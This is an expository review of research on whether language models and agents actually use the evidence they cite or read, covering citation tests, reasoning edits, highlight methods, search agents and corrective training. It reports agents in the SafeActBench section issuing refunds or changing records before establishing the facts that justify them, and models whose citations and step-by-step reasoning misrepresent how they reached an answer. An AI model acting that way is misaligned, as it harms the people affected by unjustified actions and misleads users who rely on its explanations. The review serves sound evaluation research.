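Measuring a model's internal activity requires access that most users don't have, but anyone can ask a model where its answer came from. The model may cite a page of the handbook, write out its reasoning or name the document that mattered most. Its account can be convincing even if it doesn't describe how the model reached the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (whether it reflects the model's computation) from its plausibility (whether it makes sense to people) and its utility (whether it helps them). A citation that a model adds after answering from memory can be plausible and useful without being faithful. None of the experiments below tested a model released in autumn 2026.

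### Support and cause in citations

The way a system produces citations can determine whether they are faithful. Some systems write an answer first and then search for a document that agrees with it. Others read documents before answering but find their citations in a separate search afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call both designs unfaithful by construction, because the cited document played no part in producing the answer. A model that writes citations along with its answer could cite faithfully, but is not guaranteed to.

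Wallat and colleagues propose two checks. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or arrive at the same statement in another way. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

In 2024 they ran this check on Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents and cite them. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage. The bare phrase states no fact, so the model had no good reason to cite that passage for it. When the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited,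 and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

The paper's summary describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, but that figure applies only to citations of doctored passages. The test also doesn't show that the model answered from memory, because the passage it had originally cited was still in the context. The model may have taken the answer from that passage and then added a citation to any related passage with matching words. The result shows that Command R+ could choose citations by matching words, so a citation is weak evidence that the cited passage led to the answer.

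### Correct answers with wrong sources

A correct answer can also come with a citation that doesn't support it. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF files averaging 41 pages. The models saw images of the pages and had to mark each piece of evidence by giving the coordinates of a box around it. To identify the crucial evidence, the researchers hid one piece at a time from a strong model and checked whether the model could still answer.

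Another model graded each answer from 0 to 5. A response passed if its answer scored at least 4 and its citations either matched at least 60% of the crucial pieces or scored at least 4 out of 5 for how well they supported the answer.

| Model | Average answer grade (out of 100) | Correct answer with a good citation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4% |
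| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.3 | 19.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

The first column averages partial grades, so subtracting the second column from it does not give the share of answers that were correct but badly cited. That share can still be estimated if the grader gave only whole numbers, because an answer that missed the pass mark then earned at most 3 out of 5, or 60 points. To average 85.9, Qwen3.6-Plus must have passed on at least 65% of questions. Only 17.5% of its answers both passed and had a good citation, so at least 47% were correct but badly cited. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation puts the share between about 9% and 41%.

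Ma and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Correct answers that cited the wrong page or the wrong part of a page made up 35% to 52% of failures, depending on the model. Imprecise boxes made up at most 5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 24% of questions, so if its share of wrong-source failures is within the 35% to 52% range, it gave a correct answer with the wrong source on about 8% to 12% of all questions.

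Models that cited the wrong passage may still have used the right one. Ma and colleagues had removed every question that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without the documents, so when that model later answered correctly, it had probably read the right passage, even if it cited the wrong one. In one example, its answer earned full marks, but its boxes were blank or cut off part of the evidence. Other models may have answered some questions from memory, since only Qwen3-VL-235B was used to filter them.

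### Asking which document mattered

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether a model could identify which document most affected its answer. The study's benchmark, GroupQA, has 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Each question comes with about nine web documents, some supporting "yes" and some "no". For 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn and measured how much the probability of "yes" changed.

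The model named the right document on 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% for guessing, so its reports contained some information but were usually wrong. The test is harsh because naming the runner-up counts as a complete failure, even if the two documents had nearly equal effects. Like other deletion tests, it can also miss the influence of documents that repeat one another.

Repetition itself influenced Llama's answers. When Naphade gave Llama only documents that opposed its initial answer, the model changed that answer on 62.9% of questions with up to ten different documents and on 69.8% with rewordings of a single document. A report that names one document could not show that the model had responded to repetition.

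Naphade also found that asking models to reason step by step after they had given an initial answer barely changed their answers, and concluded that the reasoning mostly justified decisions the models had already made. This result provides little evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

### Removing or corrupting a reasoning step

Researchers can test whether written reasoning affects a model's answer by editing the reasoning. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, asked 13 models to complete partial solutions to school mathematics problems. In one test, they removed the later steps of the partial solution and ended the text with "Therefore, the answer is:". In another, they changed a sum so that its result was wrong. Each test used 100 problems. The table compares accuracy with the original and edited partial solutions.

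| Model | Steps removed | Wrong sum inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 78% → 63% | 80% → 22% |
| Ministral 8B | 96% → 86% | 98% → 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91% → 91% | 95% → 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% → 97% | 98% → 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% → 98% | 99% → 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% → 98% | 98% → 99% |
| Average of all 13 | 95.2% → 93.0% | 96.4% → 78.4% |

Removing steps lowered scores by 2.2 points on average, but nearly all of the drop came from the two Ministral models. Scores did not drop for nine of the 13 models.

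A missing reasoning step differs from skipped evidence because the problem stayed in the context, with every number the model needed. A model could therefore work out the missing steps again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in one case, while Ministral 3B guessed in another. Neither response shows that the model had overlooked part of the problem.

An unchanged score after steps are removed also doesn't show that a model ignores written reasoning. Gemma 3 4B did equally well without the missing steps, but it followed the steps when they were present, losing 56 points when one sum was wrong.

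The wrong sums come closer to testing evidence use because they contradict the problem. In one problem, someone starts with 14 buttons and receives three times as many, for a total of 56. The edited solution gave the total as 54. GPT-4o mini continued from 54 and got the final answer wrong, although the original figures were still available to it. In a problem about money, Gemini 3 Flash recalculated a planted figure of $89, got the correct $33 and called the error a typo.

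### Interrupting a model's own reasoning

The partial solutions in those tests came from the benchmark. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) instead interrupted reasoning that the models had written themselves, in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine open models on 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine had solved. At five points in each solution, they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a Wikipedia paragraph or paraphrasing everything written so far. The model then wrote eight continuations and passed if at least five reached the right answer.

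Most models passed almost every time, though the smallest did worse. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph also made the median model's reasoning on mathematics problems 158% longer, not counting the inserted text, and inserting a wrong step made it 16% longer. Irrelevant text placed before a problem had shortened reasoning in an earlier experiment, so its position seems to matter. Recovery does not explain all of the extra length, because Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step from another model.

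Models often responded to a change with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait", before returning to the problem. Paraphrasing had the opposite effect, reducing the share of sentences that expressed doubt from about 15% in undisturbed reasoning to 8%. It also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although the content was the same. To test whether doubt helps, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after their changes to the logic problems. Adding it raised the pass rate by 20.5 points when the change was unrelated reasoning inserted near the start, but by at most 3.2 points for other changes at the same point.

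High recovery has at least two possible explanations. A model may notice the error and correct it, as these expressions of doubt suggest. Or it may not need the damaged step, because the question and most of the earlier reasoning are still there. In a further test, one model took over another's reasoning about 30% of the way through, just after a change. QwQ-32B passed 97.1% of the time when it continued a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning, and 99.3% when it continued its own. The small model passed 67.1% of the time with QwQ's reasoning and 65.3% with its own. The result depended mostly on which model finished the problem, so the earlier text seems to have mattered little.

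### Changing the question or the reasoning

Edits to a question are difficult to compare with edits to the reasoning, because one edit may change the meaning far more than the other. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, had Gemini 3 Flash rate each edit from 0 (no effect on the reasoning) to 3 (a clear shift in support to another of the listed answers). The ratings correlated closely with a human annotator's (0.89 for both kinds of edit).

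More than half of the reasoning edits in an existing collection scored only 0 or 1. A model that keeps its answer after such an edit may be behaving correctly, so earlier studies that used these edits may have wrongly concluded that models were ignoring their reasoning.

Le and colleagues then calculated how often edits of each strength changed the answers of four small models. With Llama 3 8B on science questions, strong edits to the question changed 84% of answers, and strong edits to the reasoning changed 29%. They also subtracted the rate for edits rated 0, which serves as a control, leaving differences of 68.5 and 24.7 percentage points. The control mattered most for questions, where edits rated 0 often changed more than 20% of answers.

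Models may still use their reasoning even though changing the question had a larger effect than changing the reasoning. A strong edit to the question usually changes the correct answer. A wrong reasoning step contradicts both the original question and the other steps, so a careful model has good reason to reject it. The pattern also had exceptions, such as sports questions, where strong edits to the reasoning affected Llama 3.2 3B far more than strong edits to the question, perhaps because the model had memorized the original questions. The experiment gave the models no documents, so it did not test evidence use directly.

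### Highlighted words

Researchers can use a program to highlight the words in the context that seem to have most influenced a model's answer, rather than asking the model to explain it. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested whether such highlights identify the passage that supplied an answer. In one example, a model's memory places the football club Newport County in Newport, while one passage places it in Ankara and another in Calgary. If the model answers "Calgary", the highlights should fall on the passage about Calgary.

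They compared four methods on five models with at most 7 billion parameters:

- Feature ablation blanks out one token at a time and measures how far the answer's score falls.
- Integrated gradients estimates each token's effect from how the answer's score responds as the input changes gradually from blank to complete.
- Attention highlighting shows which tokens an influential attention head in the last layer attended to.
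- MechLight, the researchers' own method, finds the head that most favours the model's answer over a rival answer, and shows which tokens that head attended to.

MechLight did best overall, but its five highest scores from each passage removed only 25% of the uncertainty about which of two conflicting passages the model had used, compared with 18% for feature ablation. Position also biased all four methods. In long texts, the two methods based on attention tended to favour the first passage and the other two the second, even after the researchers swapped the passages. A highlight in the first passage may therefore mean that the model drew its answer from there, or it may reflect the method's bias or the model's own sensitivity to position.

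Sun and colleagues also examined 200 cases in which a model had copied its answer from the context but none of the top five highlights included the answer. Some highlights fell on words such as "The" or on the question itself. Others fell on names next to the answer, which could still lead a reader to the right passage.

MechLight also needs both candidate answers in advance, which limits its practical use. For example, a tester who knows that only one passage mentions Calgary can identify the source from the answer alone. Highlights would be most useful when two passages agree with each other or with the model's memory, but the experiment excluded those cases because nobody knows which source the model used.

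### What an explanation adds to a deletion test

A model's explanation can suggest which text to test. Deleting each sentence of a long handbook in turn would take many runs, but if the model cites a sentence, the tester can start by replacing that one. Replacing the sentence is more conclusive than deleting it, because after a deletion the model may find and cite another sentence that gives the same fact, as some of the fact-checking models did.

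Written reasoning can also show that a sentence had some effect even though it did not determine the answer. If a model answers 25 but its reasoning includes 23, a figure it could not have produced from memory, it must have taken 23 from the handbook. If 23 never appears, the tester learns much less, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything it has processed.

Citations, written reasoning and highlights cannot replace changing the evidence and running the model again. An explanation describes a single run, but the claim that the handbook caused the answer is also about what the model would have answered if the handbook had been different.

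## Records of agents that search and read

An agent has to act to get its evidence, so a log of its actions shows whether it searched for the handbook, whether the handbook appeared in the results, and whether the agent opened it before answering 25. A tester doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account.

A final score doesn't show these distinctions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, a study from the research institute RAND, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) had language model systems sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness. Overall accuracy was between 48% and 54%. A system could get such a score by failing to find the relevant passages, or by finding them and misjudging the claims.

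The log must also record what reached the agent, because the software between a search engine and an agent can drop evidence. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) traced supporting passages through a search system used by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Of the supporting passages available to the step that picks extracts for the agent, 42.7% never reached the agent, so it could not have skipped them.

The raw logs of search agents are long and hard to follow. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts them into graphs that trace each piece of evidence from the query that found it to the final answer. Across five agents, failures visible in these graphs were more closely associated with wrong answers than were the verdicts of a language model that read the raw logs.

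### Wrong answers before and after reading

Roh and Han gave their agents two tools, one that searches a collection and returns short previews of five passages, and one that opens a passage in full. The agents answered 1,000 multi-passage questions from each of three benchmarks, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The four setups were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini at minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini at medium effort, and GPT-5 mini at minimal effort with a rule that made it read before answering. This produced 12,000 trajectories, of which 3,807 ended in a wrong answer.

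A wrong answer counts as a "discipline failure", meaning inadequate reading, in any of three cases:

- the agent opened no passage;
- a name in its answer appeared only in the previews;
- the passages it opened mentioned fewer than 80% of the names in the question.

It counts as a "post-gold-read failure" if the agent opened at least one passage that annotators had marked as supporting the right answer. Both labels can apply, for example when a question needs two passages and the agent opened only one.

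Depending on how the researchers detected names, 47% to 50% of the wrong answers had only the first label and 20% to 21% had only the second. Another 11% to 13% had both, and the rest had neither. Inadequate reading therefore looks more than twice as common as errors made after reading.

That ratio depends heavily on MuSiQue. The researchers' copy of it does not mark the supporting passages, so no answer to a MuSiQue question could get the second label. The reported accuracies imply that only 1,722 of the wrong answers came from the other two benchmarks. About 1,240 of these had the second label, so the agents had opened a supporting passage in about 72% of their failures there. The overlap between the labels also rises to 25–29%. The labels still pick out different failures, but on the benchmarks where both could apply, reading nothing useful was not the usual failure.

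Skipping is clearest when the agent opened nothing. At minimal effort, GPT-5 mini did this on 21.8% of HotpotQA questions, 26.4% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 65.5% of MuSiQue questions. The prompt allowed it to answer from a preview that contained the exact answer, so not all of these cases broke its instructions. But when Roh and Han examined 980 wrong answers given without reading, they found the answer in a preview in only 23.7% of cases. In 58.5%, nothing in the previews matched it.

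Some answers given without reading were correct. The researchers could classify 282 of these correct answers, and 12.1% of them had no connection to any supporting passage in the search results, which suggests that the agent answered from memory. For another 68.4%, the search found a supporting passage, but its preview did not contain the answer. The agent may have pieced these answers together from several previews or remembered them.

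### A rule that rejects unread answers

Under the rule, called Read-Gate, if the agent tries to answer before opening a passage, the software rejects the answer and tells the agent to open a promising passage. The table shows the rule's effect on GPT-5 mini at minimal effort, along with two controls. In one control, the prompt included a stricter instruction to read. In the other, the software inserted the full text of the top search result whenever the agent tried to answer without reading.

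| Benchmark | Gain where the agent had skipped reading | Accuracy without the rule | With the rule | Stricter prompt | Text inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +14.9 points | 79.6% | 82.8% | 79.6% | 79.5% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | +19.9 points | 64.4% | 69.7% | 61.6% | 57.0% |
| MuSiQue | +14.9 points | 34.2% | 43.6% | 37.4% | 38.1% |

The overall gains, 3.2 to 9.4 points, are smaller than the gains in the first column because the rule only affects trajectories in which the agent would otherwise have skipped reading. On MuSiQue, these were about 62% of trajectories, and 62% of the first-column gain of 14.9 points is 9.2, close to the overall gain of 9.4.

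The stricter prompt reduced skipping, but the agent still opened nothing on 12% to 48% of questions, compared with at most 3.8% under the rule.

The inserted text helped much less, which is harder to explain because it put a full passage in the context. Roh and Han suggest that an agent makes better use of a passage it chose to read. But their control differs from the rule in other ways. The text arrived as a user message, and the agent sometimes replied to it instead of answering the question. In one case, the agent thanked the user for the extra context and asked whether to re-evaluate. Such replies appeared in 21 of the 53 HotpotQA cases where the rule led to a right answer and the inserted text led to a wrong one.

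A further test on 500 MuSiQue questions presented the inserted text as the tool result of a reading action. Accuracy was 34.8% with no intervention, 39.2% with the text as a user message, 40.0% as a tool result and 43.0% with the rule. The three-point gap between the tool result and the rule is small for a test of this size. It could also reflect the choice of passage, because the software always inserted the top search result, whereas an agent forced to read opened the top result only half the time.

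The rule stopped helping when the agent already read reliably. At medium effort, GPT-5 mini skipped less evidence and answered far more questions correctly. In tests of 100 questions per benchmark, adding the rule left its accuracy unchanged on HotpotQA but lowered it by 7 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 4 on MuSiQue. Eight 2WikiMultihopQA answers went from right to wrong with the rule, all because the agent used up its ten permitted steps.

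Giving a model more room to reason can make it read less. When Roh and Han gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget of 1,024 tokens for hidden thinking, the share of questions it answered without opening a passage rose by 5.7 percentage points on HotpotQA, 24.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 42.6 on MuSiQue. Its accuracy fell by 4.4 to 7.3 points. When asked for the genus of a virus that causes fever and can damage the liver, the model without the thinking budget opened a passage and correctly answered *Flavivirus*. With the budget, it searched once, opened nothing and restated the symptoms.

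All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates of skipping may not hold for current ones.

### When forced reading opens the wrong document

A similar rule did not help in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, which tested the newer gpt-5.6-luna on 540 questions. Each question described a scientific paper that the agent had to identify among millions. With keyword searches, the right paper appeared in the results for 476 questions, but the agent looked inside it for only 191.

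The agent identified the paper correctly on 125 of those 191 questions, but on only 8 of the 285 where it saw the paper listed and did not inspect it. This difference overstates the benefit of reading, because an agent is more likely to inspect a paper that it already thinks is right. Limits on tokens or turns may also have contributed, since 167 of the 277 wrong answers in the second group came from trajectories that reached one of these limits.

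Under the study's rule, the agent had to inspect a paper after each search before it could search again or answer. It made 27.4% more inspections with the rule, but the number of questions on which it inspected the right paper rose only from 191 to 199. Accuracy stayed at 24.6%, because the agent newly answered 60 questions correctly and newly missed 60 others. The researchers could not confirm that every run used the same version of the model, so something other than the rule may have caused some of these changes.

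The two rules probably had different effects because agents opened relevant text more often under Roh and Han's rule. On the two benchmarks that mark supporting passages, 94% of the reads Roh and Han forced were of a supporting passage. In the scientific search, the right paper first appeared among the top five results on only 175 questions, so agents forced to inspect a paper often opened a different one.

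### Two files with the same result

An agent can also skip a document because it has another source for the same fact. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, found this in agents that used PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water, to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. No model scored above 46.2% without the simulator, so the questions required it.

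Each simulation produces a long report. An agent can also request a second file that gives chosen quantities from the report to more digits. The researchers compared two ways of delivering the report. In one, the software put the report into the agent's context, cutting the middle out of very long reports. In the other, the agent received a table of contents and had to open the sections it wanted.

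One question was about the pH of water after some sulfuric acid was added. The options were 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745, and the report gave 2.751. GPT-5.1 received the table of contents but opened only the file it had requested, which gave 2.75065. This rounds to 2.751, but GPT-5.1 dropped the last two digits and chose 2.750. In another trajectory, an agent wrote that 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750".

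With the table of contents, GPT-5.2 left the report unopened in 60.3% of trajectories, GPT-5.1 in 53.0%, GPT-5.4 in 41.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10.5%. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence substitution. When the agent's own file contains the right value, the agent has read the evidence in another form, so this is not skipped evidence in the strict sense. Sometimes, though, the file contained a different quantity, and the agent answered from that.

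Claude Sonnet also read its own files often, in 62.9% of trajectories, but it handled the extra digits better. When rounding a value would give the right option and truncating it would give a wrong one, Sonnet chose the wrong option in 1 of 35 trajectories, compared with 26 of 35 for GPT-5.2, 19 of 27 for GPT-5.1 and 15 of 31 for GPT-5.4.

### Computing, seeing and answering

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input. Zhang and colleagues could therefore re-run all 11,007 simulator calls that the agents had made, and compare the output with what each agent had seen. For the 137 questions with numerical answers, they measured three stages:

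- computing: the share of trajectories in which a simulation printed the correct value;
- seeing: among those, the share in which the value reached the agent, from either file;
- answering: among those in which the agent saw the value, the share in which it gave the correct answer.

If p, s and c are the three rates, then

- accuracy = p × s × c + the share of answers that were correct although the agent had not seen the value.

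| Model | Delivery of the report | Computed | Saw | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | In the context | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Table of contents | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | In the context | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | In the context | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Table of contents | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
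| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Table of contents | 86.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% |

For GPT-5.2, the product of the three rates fell from 60% with the report in the context to 47% with the table of contents. It computed the right value almost as often, so most of the loss came at the two later stages. GPT-5.4 also did worse at those stages, but it computed the right value more often with the table of contents, and its accuracy over all runs and questions barely changed. A tester who looked only at the score would have missed the decline at the later stages.

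Over all runs, the table of contents lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2. The drop for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance once we account for the study testing five models, but a more controlled experiment supports it. The researchers took GPT-5.2's trajectories on 131 questions, stopped each one at its first successful simulation, and continued it once with the report in the context and once with the table of contents. The agent could not run the simulator again, so both continuations had the same results to work from. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents, and the 95% interval for the loss was 4.6 to 14.5 points.

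### Naming the file

Zhang and colleagues then tried two instructions. One told the agents that the report was authoritative, that it printed values at the same precision as the options, and that they should not answer from their own files. The other told them to round to the nearest value instead of cutting off digits, but did not mention any file.

| Model | Added instruction | Left the report unopened | Chose the cut-off value | Correct after seeing the value |
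|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 57.0% | 11 of 15 | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Round correctly | 55.1% | 17 of 25 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Use the report | 0.0% | no cases | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 48.7% | 3 of 5 | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Round correctly | 45.9% | 14 of 19 | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Use the report | 1.6% | no cases | 99.2% |

Naming the report worked because it led the agents to a number they could copy unchanged. The rounding instruction left them with the longer number, which they kept truncating. GPT-5.4's accuracy also rose, to 81.6%, about eight points above its average with either form of delivery. Putting the report into the context whenever it fitted also nearly ended the skipping, without any instruction about which file to use.

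The researchers conclude that rounding explains only part of the loss, and more of it for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1. If we count every cut-off answer as correct, GPT-5.2's loss shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.8, while GPT-5.1's shrinks only from 10.8 to 8.5. In 12 trajectories, these two models saw both the report's value and a longer one that would mislead them if cut short, and they answered correctly in only 3. Naming the report therefore helps by keeping long numbers out of what the models read, but they still have trouble with those numbers when they see them.

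Extra digits also matter less when a question has no near-identical options. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the number and allowed a small margin of error, it still did not open the report on 97 of 145 questions. It answered 55 of those 97 correctly (57%), compared with 31 of the 48 where it had read some of the report (65%). This is not a clear difference. The team ran the Claude models without extended thinking and the GPT models at their default settings, so the results may not apply to agents that reason at length.

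### Acting before checking

Agents that issue refunds or change records can act without the evidence that would justify the action. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent asked to refund a duplicate charge. The agent might refund the right charge in the right amount without checking that it was a duplicate. The outcome would be correct, but nothing the agent had read would support it.

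The SafeActBench benchmark has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. Most require the agent to look up records before it decides what to do. A program compares the log with a list of the facts the agent had to establish and checks that each fact concerns the right person or item. For example, finding the amount of one charge does not establish the amount of another, even if the two are equal.

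The table gives three rates for five models. "Stopped early" is the share of 175 cases calling for investigation but no action in which the agent ended without acting and before finishing the investigation. "Acted early" covers 131 cases that call for one action. Among the trajectories in which the agent tried to act, it is the share in which it did so before finishing the investigation. The last column shows how often the agent succeeded when it finished investigating before first trying to act. Each cell gives the result with the model's usual agent software, such as Claude Code or Codex, and then with software that was the same for all five.

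| Model | Stopped early | Acted early | Succeeded after investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.9% / 37.1% | 38.8% / 43.2% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% / 35.4% | 45.8% / 50.4% | 97.2% / 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.4% / 25.7% | 38.9% / 39.1% | 100% / 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21.7% / 28.0% | 37.3% / 37.0% | 97.5% / 98.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.9% / 49.1% | 66.9% / 46.3% | 97.7% / 93.2% |

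Agents that finished investigating nearly always took the right action, though this may be partly because they finished more often on easier cases. These cases required about six lookups on average, and an agent that missed one counts as not having finished, just like an agent that made none. The rates therefore don't show how much evidence the agents skipped. The program seems reliable. Reviewers checked 300 of its verdicts on whether the evidence supported an action and disagreed with five.

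The agents were much better at judging evidence they were given than at finding it and acting on it themselves. On 100 of the single-action cases, GLM-5.2 in its usual software recognised 99% of the proposed actions as permissible when it received all the evidence. When it had to find the evidence and carry out the action itself, it succeeded on 33%. The second task also required carrying out the action, so not all of the gap comes from missing evidence.

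Lin and colleagues also made a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and tested DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen in their usual software. The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but still acted in about half the cases. In 65 of the 66 trajectories where they acted, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record, but the log can't show whether they noticed that it was missing.

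When a record was missing, the agents acted less often if the person making the request claimed, without support, to have checked it and found it satisfactory. DeepSeek and Qwen each acted in 6 of the 43 cases with this assurance, down from 23 without it, and GLM acted in 10, down from 20.

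## Training, prompting and decoding methods that increase evidence use

Attempts to make language models use their evidence also test why they skip it, because if changing one thing makes a model follow the text, that thing mattered. For example, when agents had been answering without opening a passage, forcing them to read raised their accuracy, so some of their errors had come from not reading. Most of the methods below are for models that already have the text in their context.

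### Amplifying the effect of the text

Context-aware decoding changes how a model chooses its words and leaves its weights alone. Shi, Han and colleagues introduced it in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023). At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the context and once without it. The method combines the two sets of scores:

- probabilities of the next token = softmax[(1 + α) × scores with the context − α × scores without it].

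The number α sets the strength of the method, and at α = 0 the model writes as usual. When there are only two possible answers, the formula reduces to

- new odds = odds with the context × (odds with the context / odds without it)^α.

Suppose the staff handbook makes a model more inclined to answer 23, but not inclined enough.

| | Probability of "23" | Probability of "25" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the handbook | 10% | 90% |
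| With the handbook | 40% | 60% |
| With the handbook, α = 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| With the handbook, α = 1 | 80% | 20% |

The handbook raises the odds of 23 sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. Setting α to 1 multiplies them by six again, to 4:1, and the model answers 23.

If the handbook had left the probabilities at 10% and 90%, the ratio in the formula would be 1, and no value of α would change the answer. So when context-aware decoding corrects an answer, the original error must have occurred because the evidence moved the model in the right direction, but not far enough. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they amplified the evidence's contribution inside the model.

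Shi, Han and colleagues reported that the method improved measures of factual accuracy by 14.3% when a LLaMA model summarized documents. It also helped substantially when the text contradicted the model's memory. But the formula amplifies any change the text makes to the model's probabilities, even if the text is irrelevant. Suppose someone asks how many days of leave employers usually give, and the context contains only a page about a 30-day notice period. If that page raises the probability of "30" from 5% to 20%, the model would normally still answer "25". With α at 1, the probability of "30" becomes 54%, so the model answers wrongly.

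### Training with and without the evidence

Li and colleagues also proposed knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT, 2023), which trains models for both controllability and robustness. Each training question comes with relevant or irrelevant context, and some of the relevant context is altered to contradict what the model remembers. The model learns to answer from the context when it is relevant and from memory when it is not. KAFT improved both properties in Google's T5 and PaLM models, whereas making the models larger had not.

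REAL, the training method that Deng and colleagues developed alongside Fact-Ablated Evaluation, also uses paired inputs, but it teaches the model to abstain when the evidence is missing. Each training claim appears once with all its sentences and once without the sentences that support the verdict. The training minimizes

- loss = −log P(correct verdict and its evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P("not enough information", no evidence | claim, remaining sentences).

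Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to the correct response when the evidence is present, but only 5% to abstaining when it is missing. The first loss term is 0.1 and the second is 3.0. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first term, so its loss for this model would be close to zero.

The annotators had not marked every supporting sentence, so some evidence could remain after the deletion. The second term would then teach the model to abstain when it should answer. To prevent this, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5 32B each pick out the evidence for every claim. They added the sentences that at least two of the models picked.

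They trained Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER alone and tested it on four benchmarks. The table gives accuracy with all the evidence present, then immediate sensitivity, which is the share of that accuracy the model lost after the first deletion. The middle column shows a matched comparison that used the same completed annotations but no examples with deleted evidence.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained only with evidence present | REAL |
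|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83% / 44% | 96% / 11% | 96% / 99% |
| SciFact | 83% / 48% | 91% / 14% | 89% / 92% |
| Climate-FEVER | 69% / 37% | 85% / 8% | 75% / 96% |
| Check-COVID | 83% / 45% | 91% / 13% | 89% / 93% |

Training only on examples that included the evidence made the model more accurate but less sensitive to the evidence being removed. Adding versions with the evidence deleted reversed this loss of sensitivity on every benchmark. REAL had a similar effect on Qwen2.5 7B, raising its sensitivity to between 87% and 99%.

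Deng and colleagues conclude that REAL does not sacrifice fact-checking performance, which holds relative to the untrained Llama. Relative to the matched comparison model, however, REAL lost 0.4 to 2.2 points of accuracy on three benchmarks and 9.9 points on Climate-FEVER. The evidence in Climate-FEVER consists of isolated sentences from several sources, and REAL may have taught the model to abstain when it had to piece evidence together. Abstaining at the start always counted as an error because the tests contained only claims whose correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted". Some of the lost verdicts may not have been grounded in the evidence anyway, since the comparison model kept 92% of its Climate-FEVER accuracy after its cited sentences were removed.

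Completing the annotations had little effect on sensitivity, which was already between 93% and 99% without it. It mainly helped the model cite evidence on benchmarks it had not trained on. On SciFact, for example, the share of responses with both a correct verdict and at least one correct citation rose from 67% to 85% with the added sentences.

REAL deletes evidence in both training and testing, so a model could pass the test by learning to check whether a relevant sentence is present and then giving a memorized verdict. In the handbook example, such a model would abstain when the leave sentence is missing and answer 25 when it is present. Replacing the evidence with a sentence that supports the opposite verdict would show whether the model uses the sentence's content.

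### Rewarding supported answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, used a score that depends partly on whether the supplied text supports the model's written reasoning. In their medical test, models read hospital records and listed likely heart conditions with reasons. The reward for each response was the sum of three parts:

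- format: 1 if the response is in the required format, otherwise 0;
- correctness: 0 to 1, depending on how many diagnoses match the reference;
- grounding: 0 to 2, depending on how well the records support the reasoning.

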